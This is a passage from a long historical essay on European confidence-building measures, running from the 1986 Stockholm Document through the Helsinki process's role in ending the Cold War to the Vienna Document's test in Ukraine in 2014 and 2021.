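The geography was just as uneven. American and Canadian territory lay outside the zone, so inspectors could not visit bases in Texas or Ontario. American and Canadian troops in Europe were inside it, and the host country had to announce their arrival if enough of them crossed the Atlantic for an exercise. Soviet forces east of the Urals were also exempt, but the zone included the most populous part of the Soviet Union.

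If inspectors found a breach, other states had no agreed penalty to impose. Barry told the Commission that they could respond by suspending their own obligations under the document. When asked what would stop the Soviets from accepting the political consequences of a violation, as they had in 1981, he replied, "Nothing." He said his point was only that those consequences would now be more serious.

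## Does announcing exercises make war less likely?

The Stockholm Document set no penalty for breaking its rules, so they could prevent a war only by changing what governments knew about each other or what they could hope to gain by attacking. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had made the general case for such measures in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control to include any military co-operation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for, whether or not anyone gave up weapons. On that view, two governments that each fear a first strike both gain by convincing the other that none is coming.

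### How a notice might prevent a war

Advance notice of a routine military exercise may help a neighbour distinguish it from preparations for an attack. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, quotes two Norwegian analysts, Johan Jørgen Holst and Karen Melander, who wrote in 1977 that confidence-building measures should convey "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Credibility is difficult to establish because an attacker can also say that its soldiers are only training.

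Advance notice of exercises also makes a surprise attack harder. An attacker that obeys the Stockholm rules tells its victim six weeks ahead where its troops will gather. If it ignores the rules, it gives the victim a reason to mobilise. In 1983 NATO's governments wanted rules that would make it difficult for the East to comply and still mount an effective attack, according to an internal list of objectives quoted by Hughes (2024) in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*. But a warning helps only if a government acts on it, and *The Stockholm Talks* pointed out that governments can ignore warnings.

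The Western allies also hoped to limit the use of manoeuvres for intimidation. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) names Soviet military pressure on other European states as a main source of instability, and records a hope that the measures would strengthen the independence of Eastern Europe. The Polish crisis showed how little the measures could do about this, because even an accurate notice does not calm a neighbour that the sender wants to frighten. In August 1980, while Polish workers were on strike, East Germany announced an exercise with about 40,000 troops on its own territory and in nearby parts of the Baltic. A later SIPRI history of the measures, by Zdzislaw Lachowski, treats the crisis as proof that governments could use the procedures for blackmail. The following spring, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised in Poland without notice, supposedly because they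 had fewer than 25,000 troops between them. Lachowski's account of Zapad-81 differs from Barry's. He writes that Moscow did announce the exercise, but left out its name and the number of troops, and gave as its location an area about as large as Poland.

Contact between officers was supposed to work more slowly. Holst argued in 1983 that rivals who co-operated on minor military matters would come to see that they had common interests. NATO officials noted that exchanges between Eastern and Western forces, including visits by warships and aircraft squadrons, rose sharply in 1975 and then declined slightly each year. They thought such contacts might build confidence in the long run, but expected the process to be "slow and unspectacular". Warsaw Pact governments declined invitations to observe NATO's exercises until the second half of 1977, possibly because they had long attacked those exercises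 in their propaganda and attending would have looked like approval.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much a government can learn from a notice. Suppose a rival's troops are gathering near its border, and the government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are preparing an attack. The rival announces 98 per cent of its peaceful exercises, but would announce only 10 per cent of its attack preparations because it wants surprise. Out of 10,000 such gatherings, 9,900 would be peaceful exercises and 100 would be attack preparations.

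| | Peaceful | Attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Attackers announce 10 per cent** | | | |
| Announced | 9,702 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Unannounced | 198 | 90 | about 31% |
| **Attackers announce 90 per cent** | | | |
| Announced | 9,702 | 90 | about 0.9% |
| Unannounced | 198 | 10 | about 5% |

In the first case, a notice lowers the neighbour's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and a missing notice raises it to about 31 per cent. More than two thirds of unannounced gatherings are still harmless, so a government that mobilised every time would usually be wrong. It therefore needs a quick way to check, such as demanding an inspection.

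In the second case, attackers have learned to send notices. An announced exercise leaves the estimate at about 0.9 per cent, almost where it started, so the neighbour learns almost nothing from it. If the neighbour still trusted notices as before, it would underestimate the danger ninefold and could be worse off than with no rules at all.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture reassures a rival only if a government with aggressive aims would lose too much by copying it. An attacker could easily send a false notice of an exercise, but letting foreign officers watch the troops and fly over the area could expose its preparations. Observers and inspectors therefore give a notice most of its value. By the same test, Gorbachev sent a much stronger signal in December 1988 when he announced that he would disband six tank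 divisions stationed in Eastern Europe, because an attacker would have needed those tanks.

The result also depends on how suspicious the neighbour already was. A neighbour that had put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000 would raise its estimate only to about one in 2,200 after a missing notice. Nobody expected Austria to invade anyone when it gave three days' notice of an exercise in February 1987 instead of the required 42. Yugoslavia was also late with a notice that October. According to SIPRI (1989), no other government complained publicly about either case.

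### The record from 1987 to 1990

In late August 1987 American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk. It was the first inspection under the Stockholm Document, and the first time since 1978 that American officers had observed an exercise on Soviet territory. British inspectors followed in September, visiting Soviet and East German troops around Wittenberg and Cottbus. The State Department reported that both governments were satisfied, although there had been questions about restricted areas and the British had trouble with their radios. Soviet inspectors went to a NATO exercise near Istanbul in October and to another in West Germany three weeks later.

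By December 1988, SIPRI had counted 86 announced activities, 35 of them with foreign observers. It had also counted 18 inspections, five in 1987 and 13 in 1988. The table combines SIPRI's figures with the British government's count of exercises open to observers in 1987, from Hansard (1988). The 1989 figures are for planned activities.

| | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activities in the annual calendar | 47 | 38 | 31 |
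| Of these, Warsaw Pact | 25 | 22 | 17 |
| Of these, NATO | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Activities with observers | 17 | about 18 | 16 |

Eight of the 17 Warsaw Pact exercises planned for 1989 involved 13,000 troops or slightly more, just enough to require notice. Their commanders could have avoided giving notice by leaving out a few hundred soldiers, but evidently did not think it worthwhile. However, these exercises were too small to require observers.

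Some governments did more than the rules required. Finland invited observers from every participating state to an exercise with 13,000 troops in April 1988. A month earlier, observers at a Soviet-Czechoslovak exercise could use their own cameras and dictaphones for most of the programme.

NATO and the Warsaw Pact each carried out nine of the 18 inspections, and only two concerned unannounced activities. Governments therefore seem to have used inspections mainly to check notices they had received, and partly to match the other side's visits. The inspections gave both sides useful practice, but were a weak test of whether inspectors would find an exercise that a government was trying to hide.

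No inspecting state alleged that what it saw contradicted the notice. Inspectors did complain of late starts, of areas their hosts put off limits, and of not being able to see the full extent of an exercise clearly. Schärli, who had taken part in the Stockholm negotiations, thought the reports on all 18 inspections showed a general will to comply, but he mentioned rumours that some hosts or inspectors had not respected the spirit of the agreement.

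The one complaint about compliance in 1988 came from the East. The United States had forecast that 60,000 to 75,000 troops would take part in Certain Challenge, an exercise in West Germany. The figure in the later calendar was 97,000, and 128,500 took part. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia complained that West Germany should have sent a forecast two years ahead. Both Western governments rejected this, and SIPRI's analysts agreed with them that the duty fell on the United States because the troops were American. The complaint was weak under the rules, but the largest gap between forecast and actual troop numbers in these two years was on the Western side.

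In 1989 there were complaints that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to work out which troops they were watching. In October, British ministers nevertheless told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document (Hansard, 1989). In December 1990 they called its implementation generally a success and said that inspections on demand had become routine (Hansard, 1990).

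### The sceptics' case

Complying was also easy in these years. In September 1988, American officers told a congressional panel that Soviet leaders were very averse to risk and that there was little danger of a surprise attack at short notice. By contrast, Lachowski calls the record of 1975 to 1985 "generally disappointing". Warsaw Pact governments evaded the rules in 1981, when Poles had reason to fear an invasion, and followed them closely once hardly anyone feared one. The successor rules did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

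The best-known sceptic is Desjardins (2004), whose *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* first appeared in the 1990s, when diplomats were recommending such measures for many other regions. She argues that enthusiasts oversold the idea and underrated the obstacles to agreements that matter. In her view, negotiating the measures takes as much effort as other ways of managing a conflict and can fail just as easily, but achieves far less. As Fisher quotes her, specialists had also begun to apply the label to almost any dealings between states, their aim had moved "from enhancing military security to enhancing cooperation", and governments could end up pursuing the process at the expense of their safety.

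The order of events also supports the sceptics. Fisher links the start of each phase in Europe to an earlier political change. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, the measures of 1975 followed the settlement over Germany and Berlin, and Gorbachev's change of policy opened the way to the Vienna Document of 1990. Eastern diplomats had likewise argued at the Belgrade meeting in 1977 and 1978 that any development of the measures had to depend on progress in détente, though they had an interest in saying so because they wanted to block new measures.

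Hughes finds little sign that the measures persuaded either alliance of the other's good intentions, and gives three reasons. Both sides bargained competitively over the rules and left gaps in what they had to show. Adding "security" to "confidence" shifted attention from what an adversary's government meant to do to what its army could do. And the rules did not keep up with new military technology. He considers Soviet suspicion of Able Archer, a NATO command exercise held in November 1983, the most dangerous misreading of this kind, although historians disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. The Stockholm rules would probably not have required notice of the exercise, since it involved headquarters rather than large numbers of troops in the field.

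### Replies to the sceptics

Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002), in *Success or Failure?*, call the measures a success and stress that the two alliances agreed on them amid enmity and distrust, while the talks on troop cuts failed. The point about enmity and distrust is only partly convincing for Stockholm, because the Soviet Union made its decisive concession after Gorbachev took power.

The early record supports them better. By February 1979, NATO's officials had counted nine Warsaw Pact exercises with more than 25,000 troops, and the East had announced all nine with the required 21 days' notice. One was in the Caucasus, where the Final Act did not require notice. The notices contained little information, but a very secretive military had followed a voluntary rule for more than three years while détente was faltering. The same officials thought it too early to say whether this had increased confidence.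 They also expected the measures to be of limited use in a crisis, as events in Poland soon showed.

Other defenders claim an indirect effect. Lundin argues that the measures helped prepare for both conventional and nuclear disarmament. A history of the American inspection agency, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Stockholm agreement the first step in the arms control of the late 1980s. More than three months after the inspection near Minsk, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished their medium-range missiles and also provided for inspections on the ground. SIPRI's analysts considered the Stockholm rules a precedent for the treaty. But Gorbachev accepted both sets of inspectors, so his change of policy could have led to the treaty even if the Stockholm talks had failed. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*,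 calls the measures essential to better relations between East and West but concedes that they were secondary to formal arms control.

Fisher leaves three possibilities open: the measures changed how the two sides saw each other, they reinforced a change already under way, or they made no difference. The second fits the record best, because Soviet policy began to change first. Inspectors near Minsk could then confirm the change, so Western governments had less need to take Gorbachev's word for it.

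### Evidence that could settle the question

Counting wars cannot show whether announcing exercises makes war less likely. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not fight each other after 1975, but they had not fought in the previous 20 years either, when neither had to announce its exercises.

Intelligence and staff records would be more useful. If the measures mattered, some records should show officers lowering an estimate or cancelling an alert because a notice matched the activity they saw. They might also show a government changing its plans because it expected inspectors. If the sceptics are right, Western estimates of the Soviet threat should have fallen before the inspectors' reports came in, and should have fallen just as much for forces the rules did not cover.

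The Stockholm Document did not cover the Soviet navy's independent exercises, yet SIPRI reports that Soviet naval activity in the Norwegian Sea fell from 456 sea days in 1985 to 114 in 1987. Moscow was evidently willing to reduce military activity without being required to, which suggests that much of the calm on land would also have come without the Stockholm measures. But Western governments would have had fewer ways to verify that calm.

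## Did the process help to end the Cold War?

Communist governments lost power across most of Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989, fourteen years after their leaders signed the Final Act. Historians who give the CSCE some of the credit mostly point to its human rights clauses, since the notices of military exercises probably did little more than make a friendlier Soviet policy easier to check. Thomas (2001) makes the boldest case, arguing in *The Helsinki Effect* that the human rights norms of 1975 contributed directly to the end of communism.

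His argument has several steps. Communist governments accepted the clauses to get the rest of the package, then published them at home because the Final Act required every signatory to do so. Their citizens quoted the text when they complained to them. Activists, journalists and officials in the West took up the complaints and raised them at the review meetings. Governments that arrested people then began to lose things they wanted, such as trade, credit or a good name, and this helped reformers in the ruling parties. Any of these steps could fail. People might have protested just as much without the Final Act, or governments might have been able to arrest the protesters without losing much.

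### Citizens take up the text

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov told foreign journalists in Moscow that he and ten others had formed a group to monitor how the Soviet Union was carrying out the Final Act. One of the ten was Elena Bonner, the wife of Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident. The Moscow Helsinki Group collected evidence about prisoners, persecuted believers and people refused exit permits, and addressed its reports to the governments that had signed the Act. Within a year similar groups had started in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

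Soviet dissidents had been asking their government to obey its own laws since the 1960s. The Final Act let them appeal to the 34 other governments that had signed it, which were due to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review how it was being carried out. This group probably would not have existed without the Act.

The link to the Final Act is weaker in Czechoslovakia. In January 1977 more than 240 people signed Charter 77, a declaration that the government was ignoring rights it had promised to respect. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its first three spokesmen. The signatories cited the Final Act, but they relied at least as much on two United Nations human rights treaties. These had come into force in Czechoslovakia in 1976 and, unlike the Final Act, were legally binding. The trial of some rock musicians pushed many of the signatories to act.

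In Poland the main cause of organised opposition was the price of food. Intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee in September 1976 to help people punished for striking that June against price rises. Shipyard workers in Gdańsk struck in August 1980, and their first demand cited an International Labour Organization convention. They created Solidarity, a union that soon had around ten million members. A Polish Helsinki committee appeared only after martial law had driven Solidarity underground.

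### Help from abroad

Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* traces how the complaints spread beyond the Soviet bloc. It describes a network of activists in several countries who made human rights a central subject of East-West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. The network included the US Helsinki Commission and Helsinki Watch, which a group of New Yorkers founded in 1978 and which grew into Human Rights Watch. Bloed (2023), reviewing the book, assumes that the CSCE played some role and reads Snyder as making the separate point that the activists mattered too.

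The distinction is useful because campaigners did not need a diplomatic conference. Amnesty International had been writing letters about prisoners since 1961. The CSCE added meetings at which a Soviet ambassador had to listen. In an edited volume reviewed by Pap (2025), Snyder and Nicolas Badalassi complain of the "Kissingerization" of Cold War history and prefer to study activists and mid-level diplomats. This is a sensible correction for the CSCE, since mid-level diplomats had pressed hardest for the third basket.

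The network's influence was most direct in Bulgaria. In October 1989 the CSCE held a meeting on the environment in Sofia, and a local group, Ecoglasnost, used the presence of foreign delegates to collect signatures in the city centre. Police beat the activists, and Western delegations protested. Two weeks later the party removed Todor Zhivkov, who had led it for 35 years. But his colleagues had already been plotting against him, and they acted the day after the Berlin Wall opened.

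### What it cost to arrest people

KGB chairman Yuri Andropov reported on Soviet dissidents in December 1975, before any of the monitoring groups existed. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), he concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. He counted 860 political prisoners, and 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment", usually a warning, from 1971 to 1974. He estimated that hostile elements numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

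Six months after Orlov's announcement, the KGB reported to the Central Committee on the group's "anti-Soviet goals", and in January 1977 it proposed measures to stop the groups in Moscow, Ukraine and Lithuania. Both memoranda are in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups*. Police arrested Orlov and Alexander Ginzburg in February and Anatoly Shcharansky in March. By the end of that month, the KGB had written another memorandum on how the American embassy and the foreign press were reacting.

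The reaction evidently mattered a little. A document of 1 April 1978, also in the Bukovsky Archive, concerns delaying the trials until a "politically suitable time". The Belgrade meeting had closed three weeks earlier. In May a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and in July another gave Shcharansky 13 years. Foreign attention may have affected the trial dates, but it did not keep the defendants out of the camps. Other members of the Moscow group emigrated under pressure. By September 1982 only three remained free and in the country, and they disbanded the group.

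This fact is the hardest to reconcile with the strong claim. The claim's defenders can answer that the prisoners gave Western delegates names to raise at Madrid, which kept the subject under discussion until a Soviet leader was willing to listen. That is true, but it makes the change of leader the main explanation.

Emigration figures support the same conclusion. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, fewer than 1,000 in 1986, and about 19,000 in 1988, though the Final Act's promises on exit permits were the same in all three years. Moscow let more or fewer people leave as its relations with Washington, and its own policy, changed. East Germany fits Thomas's argument better. In 1984 it approved tens of thousands of applications to leave. Morgan thinks it did so partly because it felt bound to honour what it had signed, but it had also just received large loans guaranteed by West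 Germany.

### Why Moscow did not walk out

If the criticism hurt, the Soviet Union could have stopped attending, and the CSCE would have ended. Morgan argues that it stayed because Brezhnev needed legitimacy. In his account, governments in both East and West were losing authority at home in the late 1960s, and Brezhnev tried to rebuild his by presenting himself as the man who had brought peace, with the Final Act as proof. His government copied the Act's ten principles into the Soviet constitution of 1977, and after that it could hardly disown them.

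Several historians questioned this argument in a roundtable reprinted in Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020). Gottfried Niedhart doubted that the West had suffered any such crisis, and asked whether the Final Act had really shaped the imagination of leaders such as Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania or Erich Honecker in East Germany. Vladislav Zubok, who grew up in the Soviet Union, was sceptical about the influence of human rights activists there. Francis Sempa, in a review of *The Final Act*, thought Morgan had overstated the importance of his subject. Morgan's point about the constitution still holds despite these objections. It explains why Moscow stayed in the talks during years when it got little from them except abuse, though not why it eventually did what the other states were asking.

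### Vienna, 1986 to 1989

When the third review meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, Shevardnadze surprised the other delegations by offering to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments said they would come only if the Soviet record improved. The offer had given them back the kind of leverage they had when Brezhnev wanted his summit.

The following month Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, died in prison after a long hunger strike. One day later, on 9 December, senior officials including the head of the KGB signed a report, held in the Bukovsky Archive, on ending Sakharov's internal exile and pardoning Bonner. Such a report takes more than a day to prepare, so Marchenko's death probably did not prompt it. Over the next two years Moscow freed hundreds of political prisoners and stopped jamming Western radio stations, and in January 1989 the United States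 and Britain agreed to the Moscow conference.

The Vienna concluding document, dated 15 January 1989, went much further than the Final Act. Its signatories promised to respect everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, and to return. Officials would normally have one month to decide on a family visit, and three months on a family reunion or a marriage. The signatories also accepted that citizens had the right to monitor whether governments kept their CSCE promises and to form groups to do so, as Orlov had done before he was sent to a labour camp for it.

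Governments also no longer had to save their complaints for the next meeting. Under what diplomats called the human dimension mechanism, any state could at any time

- ask another for information about a human rights case, and expect a reply;
- demand a bilateral meeting about it;
- inform all the other participants;
- raise it at the next conference.

The target could not veto any of this. But there was no deadline for the reply, and no penalty for a useless one.

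Czechoslovak police arrested Havel the day after the document's date, and a court later sentenced him to nine months in prison. Romania had let the text pass, as the consensus rule allowed, but declared that it would not carry out the parts it disliked.

Even so, the new promises had some effect that year. In September Hungary let thousands of East German holidaymakers cross into Austria. A 1969 treaty required Hungary to stop them, but its government suspended the treaty, citing its human rights obligations. Bonn had promised Hungary new credit around the same time. Historians may never know which mattered more, but without the obligations Hungary would have had no other agreement to cite for breaking the treaty.

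### Other explanations

Many scholars think the causes lay elsewhere. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union retreated because it was falling behind. Western companies had begun to spread research and production across many countries, and the isolated Soviet economy could not share in the gains. Growth had become very slow, while the armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of output. On this view, economic trouble produced the "new thinking" of Gorbachev's circle, so ideas from Helsinki add little to the explanation.

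A related account, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015), stresses Western pressure. It argues that better economic performance let Washington and its allies sustain a long competition that eventually bankrupted Moscow.

Both accounts explain why Soviet leaders needed a change better than they explain why those leaders chose the change they did. A poor and heavily armed state can also cut its commitments slowly and shoot protesters, but Gorbachev refused to do so. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the countries of Eastern Europe, where more than 600,000 Soviet troops were stationed, could choose their own path. In August 1989, as Poland was about to get a government led by non-communists, he told the Polish party leader by telephone that another round of martial law was impossible. Timothy Garton Ash quotes the leader's diary on the call in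 The New York Review of Books. He also reports that Gorbachev answered "Probably not" when asked years later whether he would have done the same had he known where it would lead.

In an interview with Princeton University, Stephen Kotkin points out that the dissidents of 1989 had been just as heroic in 1979, when no regime collapsed. He focuses instead on the communist elites, who he argues no longer believed by the 1980s that history was on their side. They had borrowed Western money to modernise, could not sell enough to repay it, and took new loans to service the old ones. Once Gorbachev withdrew his protection, a few demonstrations set off something like a bank run. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Uncivil Society*, Kotkin thinks only Poland had an organised opposition.

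Garton Ash, who stood in many of the crowds, calls this "revisionism on stilts". He objects that states can live with heavy debts for a long time, and that people in a bank run have no leaders and no plan for a better bank. He is more convincing than Kotkin about Prague. The crowd there wanted Havel as president, and Civic Forum, which Charter 77's members helped to found within days of the first big demonstration, organised a general strike. But Kotkin is right that Charter 77 had fewer than 2,000 signatories after twelve years and could not have moved a government that was prepared to fight.

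### Comparing countries

If signing the Final Act was decisive, countries that signed should have changed in ways that others did not.

| Country | In the CSCE from 1975? | Organised opposition before 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Very large | Negotiations, then a partly free election in June 1989 |
| Hungary | Yes | Small | Negotiations, with reformers in the ruling party |
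| East Germany | Yes | Small, mostly around churches | Mass flight and demonstrations, autumn 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia | Yes | Small | Demonstrations and a general strike, November 1989 |
| Romania | Yes | Almost none | Uprising with more than 1,000 dead, December 1989 |
| Albania | No | Almost none | Protests and elections, 1990 to 1992 |
| China | No | Students and workers, briefly | The army crushed the protests in June 1989, and the party still rules |

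Romania signed every document but remained one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe until the regime's last week, so signing was not enough to make a government less repressive. A regime could also fall without having signed, as Albania's did, although Albanians had by then seen all the neighbouring regimes fall.

Romania also lacked other sources of pressure on its government. It had no Soviet troops on its soil, so Gorbachev had little protection to withdraw. It had repaid its foreign debts by the spring of 1989, by imposing terrible hardship on its people, so Western lenders had no leverage over it. Its police had left no group strong enough to invoke the Final Act for long. Written promises seem to have had force where a government depended on somebody who cared about them.

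Zubok raises China as a challenge to the view that norms brought down communism. China's leaders rejected the principles that Brezhnev had signed, and they kept power. He suggests that Soviet elites, unlike Chinese ones, thought of themselves as Europeans and wanted to be accepted as such. This would help to explain why a European conference could embarrass Soviet elites, but it also means that the same conference might not have embarrassed Chinese ones.

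### Cause, manner and rules

Writers on Helsinki often fail to distinguish three claims: that the process brought communism down, that it helped communism end peacefully, and that it supplied the rules for Europe afterwards.

The evidence that the Helsinki process caused the end of the Cold War is weak, and Morgan himself rejects the claim. He writes in the roundtable that Gorbachev "might well have implemented the same policies" had the CSCE never taken place. Popular articles nevertheless revived the claim for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The National Post's *How the Helsinki Accords helped end communism* (2025) said that the accords had "forced the Soviets to honour human rights", but the Soviets held Orlov in a labour camp after signing them. Other anniversary pieces were more careful. The Centre for European Reform's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025) describes pressure that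 built up gradually as Western governments and dissidents demanded that communist regimes keep their word. The Netherlands Helsinki Committee's *50 Years Since Helsinki* (2025) credits the accords with opening space for dissent even though they contained no binding guarantees. The careers of Havel and other signatories of Charter 77 support this narrower claim.

The case is stronger that the process influenced how communism ended. Morgan shows Gorbachev using the Final Act against reluctant colleagues, for example by telling the Politburo that the third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming radio stations. Even if he cited the obligation to justify what he already wanted to do, the argument could have sped up change by winning over colleagues. The opposition had also spent years asking governments to keep signed promises, and its leaders were ready to negotiate when the time came.

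Fear of bloodshed also helped keep the revolutions of 1989 peaceful. On 9 October the East German authorities had 8,000 armed men ready in Leipzig and had told hospitals to prepare beds. Chinese troops had killed protesters in Beijing four months earlier, on the day of Poland's election, and Garton Ash thinks the pictures made both reform communists and opposition leaders in Europe try harder to avoid a clash. Nobody has found a way to tell how much of this restraint was due to Helsinki and how much to Tiananmen.

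The strongest case that the process helped to end the Cold War rests on the rules it set. In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked Gorbachev whether the Final Act's right to choose alliances applied to a united Germany, and Gorbachev, to the dismay of his advisers, agreed that it did. Niedhart doubts that the Final Act influenced Gorbachev and says money decided the negotiations. West Germany did pay about 12 billion marks and lend another three billion interest-free, mostly towards the cost of moving Soviet troops home. But the money does not explain the form of the settlement, which followed the Final Act's sentence on peaceful change that Bonn had fought for in 1974. When diplomats met that summer to draft the Charter of Paris, the chief American delegate found "broad agreement about the basic underlying concepts", and they finished in months.

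Gorbachev wanted the CSCE to replace both alliances, or at least to stand above them, but Washington would not accept limits on NATO's freedom to act. United Germany stayed in NATO, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and the CSCE got three small offices.

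## How did the later warning and monitoring system perform in Ukraine?

In November 1990, a few days before the CSCE's leaders founded its three small offices, its members adopted stricter rules on military openness. The rules were easy to follow at first, because the Warsaw Pact was falling apart and the Soviet army was going home. They faced a much harder test in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the forum and had accepted the same rules when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

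### What the Vienna Document added

The first Vienna Document (CSCE, 1990) kept the Stockholm measures and added new ones. Governments revised the text several times, and the version that applied in Ukraine was the *Vienna Document 2011* (OSCE, 2011).

The main addition was a yearly exchange of data on forces, which NATO had failed to get in Stockholm. Every December, each government tells the others how it organises its land and air forces, where it bases its units in peacetime, and how many troops and major weapons they have. Foreign officers can then visit a unit to check the data. According to Anthony, in *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures*, a state must accept between one and 15 of these evaluation visits a year, although it can refuse one if the unit is away.

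The thresholds also came down as armies shrank.

| Subject | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Land activities to announce 42 days ahead | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces |
| Land activities open to observers | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces |
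| Landings and parachute drops open to observers | 5,000 troops | 3,500 troops |
| Largest activities | Above 40,000 troops only if in the calendar | Only one above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in three years |
| Yearly data on forces | None | Yes, with visits to check |
| Inspections a state must accept | Three a year | Three a year |

The later system kept the old exemption for alerts, also called snap exercises, and the loophole for exercises split between commanders. Schmidt writes in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management* that many countries put their main units under separate commands to stay below the limits.

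### Asking about unusual activity

The third chapter of the Vienna Document contains a procedure for cases that the calendar and the notices miss. It has four steps.

1. A worried state sends a request for an explanation, with a copy to every participant. It gives the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type of activity and the place.
2. The other state has 48 hours to reply.
3. If the reply does not satisfy the first state, it can ask for a meeting, which has to take place within another 48 hours. Other interested states may come.
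4. Either state can then call a meeting of all participants. This is a joint session of the OSCE's two standing bodies in Vienna, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which can recommend ways to calm the situation.

Under the consensus rule, a joint recommendation needs the agreement of the state under suspicion. The procedure covers "unusual and unscheduled" activities that are "militarily significant" and take place outside the troops' normal peacetime locations. That state also has some room to argue that the procedure does not apply, because the document does not define "unusual".

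Austria and Italy were the first to use the procedure, in 1991, when Yugoslav forces were fighting in Slovenia near their borders. Yugoslavia answered that this was a domestic conflict and told them little. By Schmidt's count, governments used the procedure seven times up to the war in Georgia in 2008, and in most cases the replies did not satisfy them.

One of those cases later embarrassed the West. In 1999 Belarus asked NATO governments about their preparations for war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo. It did not get the information it wanted, and the United States argued that complying would endanger NATO's operations. The allies did let Russian and Belarusian inspectors see some of the preparations.

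### Crimea, February and March 2014

In early 2013, Russia began holding large snap exercises, which it said were a test of its military reforms. On 26 February 2014, four days after Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, Russia announced another, with 38,000 soldiers. Lüdeking (2015), in *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, explains that Russia invited no observers because none of the exercise's separate parts was large enough to require them. Swiss, Lithuanian and Ukrainian teams carried out inspections in March and found no breach of the rules. These three inspections used up Russia's quota for the year, and Russia refused any more.

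The exercise nevertheless seems to have helped Russia take Crimea. According to a military history that Anthony cites in *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, the exercise put forces in position for the operation and hid the movement of special forces and airborne troops. The inspectors' finding may still have been correct, because a government could prepare an attack this way without breaking the notification rules.

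The Vienna Document encourages a state to invite foreign visitors to an area that worries its neighbours. According to the OSCE (2014), no state had done so until Ukraine invited all the participants in early March 2014. By 9 March, 30 of them had sent 56 people, but armed men kept the visitors out of Crimea. *Shots Fired as OSCE Mission Refused Entry to Crimea* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reports that on their third attempt, someone fired warning shots as they approached a checkpoint at Armyansk. They went back to Kherson, and others toured southern and eastern Ukraine until 20 March, by which time Russia had declared Crimea part of its territory.

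### Russian troops at the border, spring 2014

Between March and May, Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Estonia all asked Russia about its troops near the Ukrainian border. On 28 March, the United States asked about the purpose and duration of the activities, the size of the forces and the units they came from, according to *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, by the American ambassador to the OSCE (Baer, 2014).

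Russia sent partial answers. It missed the meeting of all participants on 7 April, attended only the very end of a second on 17 April, and missed a third on 30 April. Its ambassador explained the last absence by saying he had already discussed the troops that morning, according to TASS's *Russia refrains from attending OSCE Permanent Council meeting on Ukraine*.

The Russian foreign ministry gave fuller reasons, reported in Interfax's *Daily activities by Russian troops on their national territory pose no threat*. It called the activities ordinary and cited the March inspections as proof. It would not meet the Americans until they showed that the troops exceeded the thresholds for notice and observation. It also reminded them of 1999, which was fair but did not explain what the troops were doing. The American delegation answered in *On Russian Military Activities Near Ukraine's Border* (Baer,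 2014) that a state may use the procedure whether or not troops exceed those thresholds, and that about 40,000 Russian troops were still around the border.

Ukraine also invited extra inspections on its own side. Between March and December it accepted 17, carried out by experts from 24 countries. On 25 April separatists in the eastern town of Sloviansk seized a German-led team of eight inspectors and its Ukrainian escorts. They showed the inspectors to the press two days later, released one, a Swede, for medical reasons, and held the others until 3 May. Schmidt thinks the separatists feared that inspectors would reveal their positions to the Ukrainian army. Regular inspections in the area stopped.

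Moscow complained that these visits had little to do with checking Ukraine's compliance and were a show of support for one side in a war. There was some truth in this. Schmidt writes that Western countries used the inspections to support Ukraine's sovereignty, and that both sides misused some of them to make one-sided statements. In addition, most of the figures Ukraine reported at the end of 2014 were a year old. But the visits had a calming effect outside the conflict area, where they indicated that Russia's other large manoeuvres did not threaten its neighbours.

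### Rehearsal, spring 2021

On 30 March 2021, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that Russia had placed 28 battalion tactical groups along the border and in occupied territory, according to UNIAN's *Russia refuses to explain military buildup at Ukraine borders* (2021). A battalion tactical group is a unit of several hundred soldiers with its own tanks and artillery.

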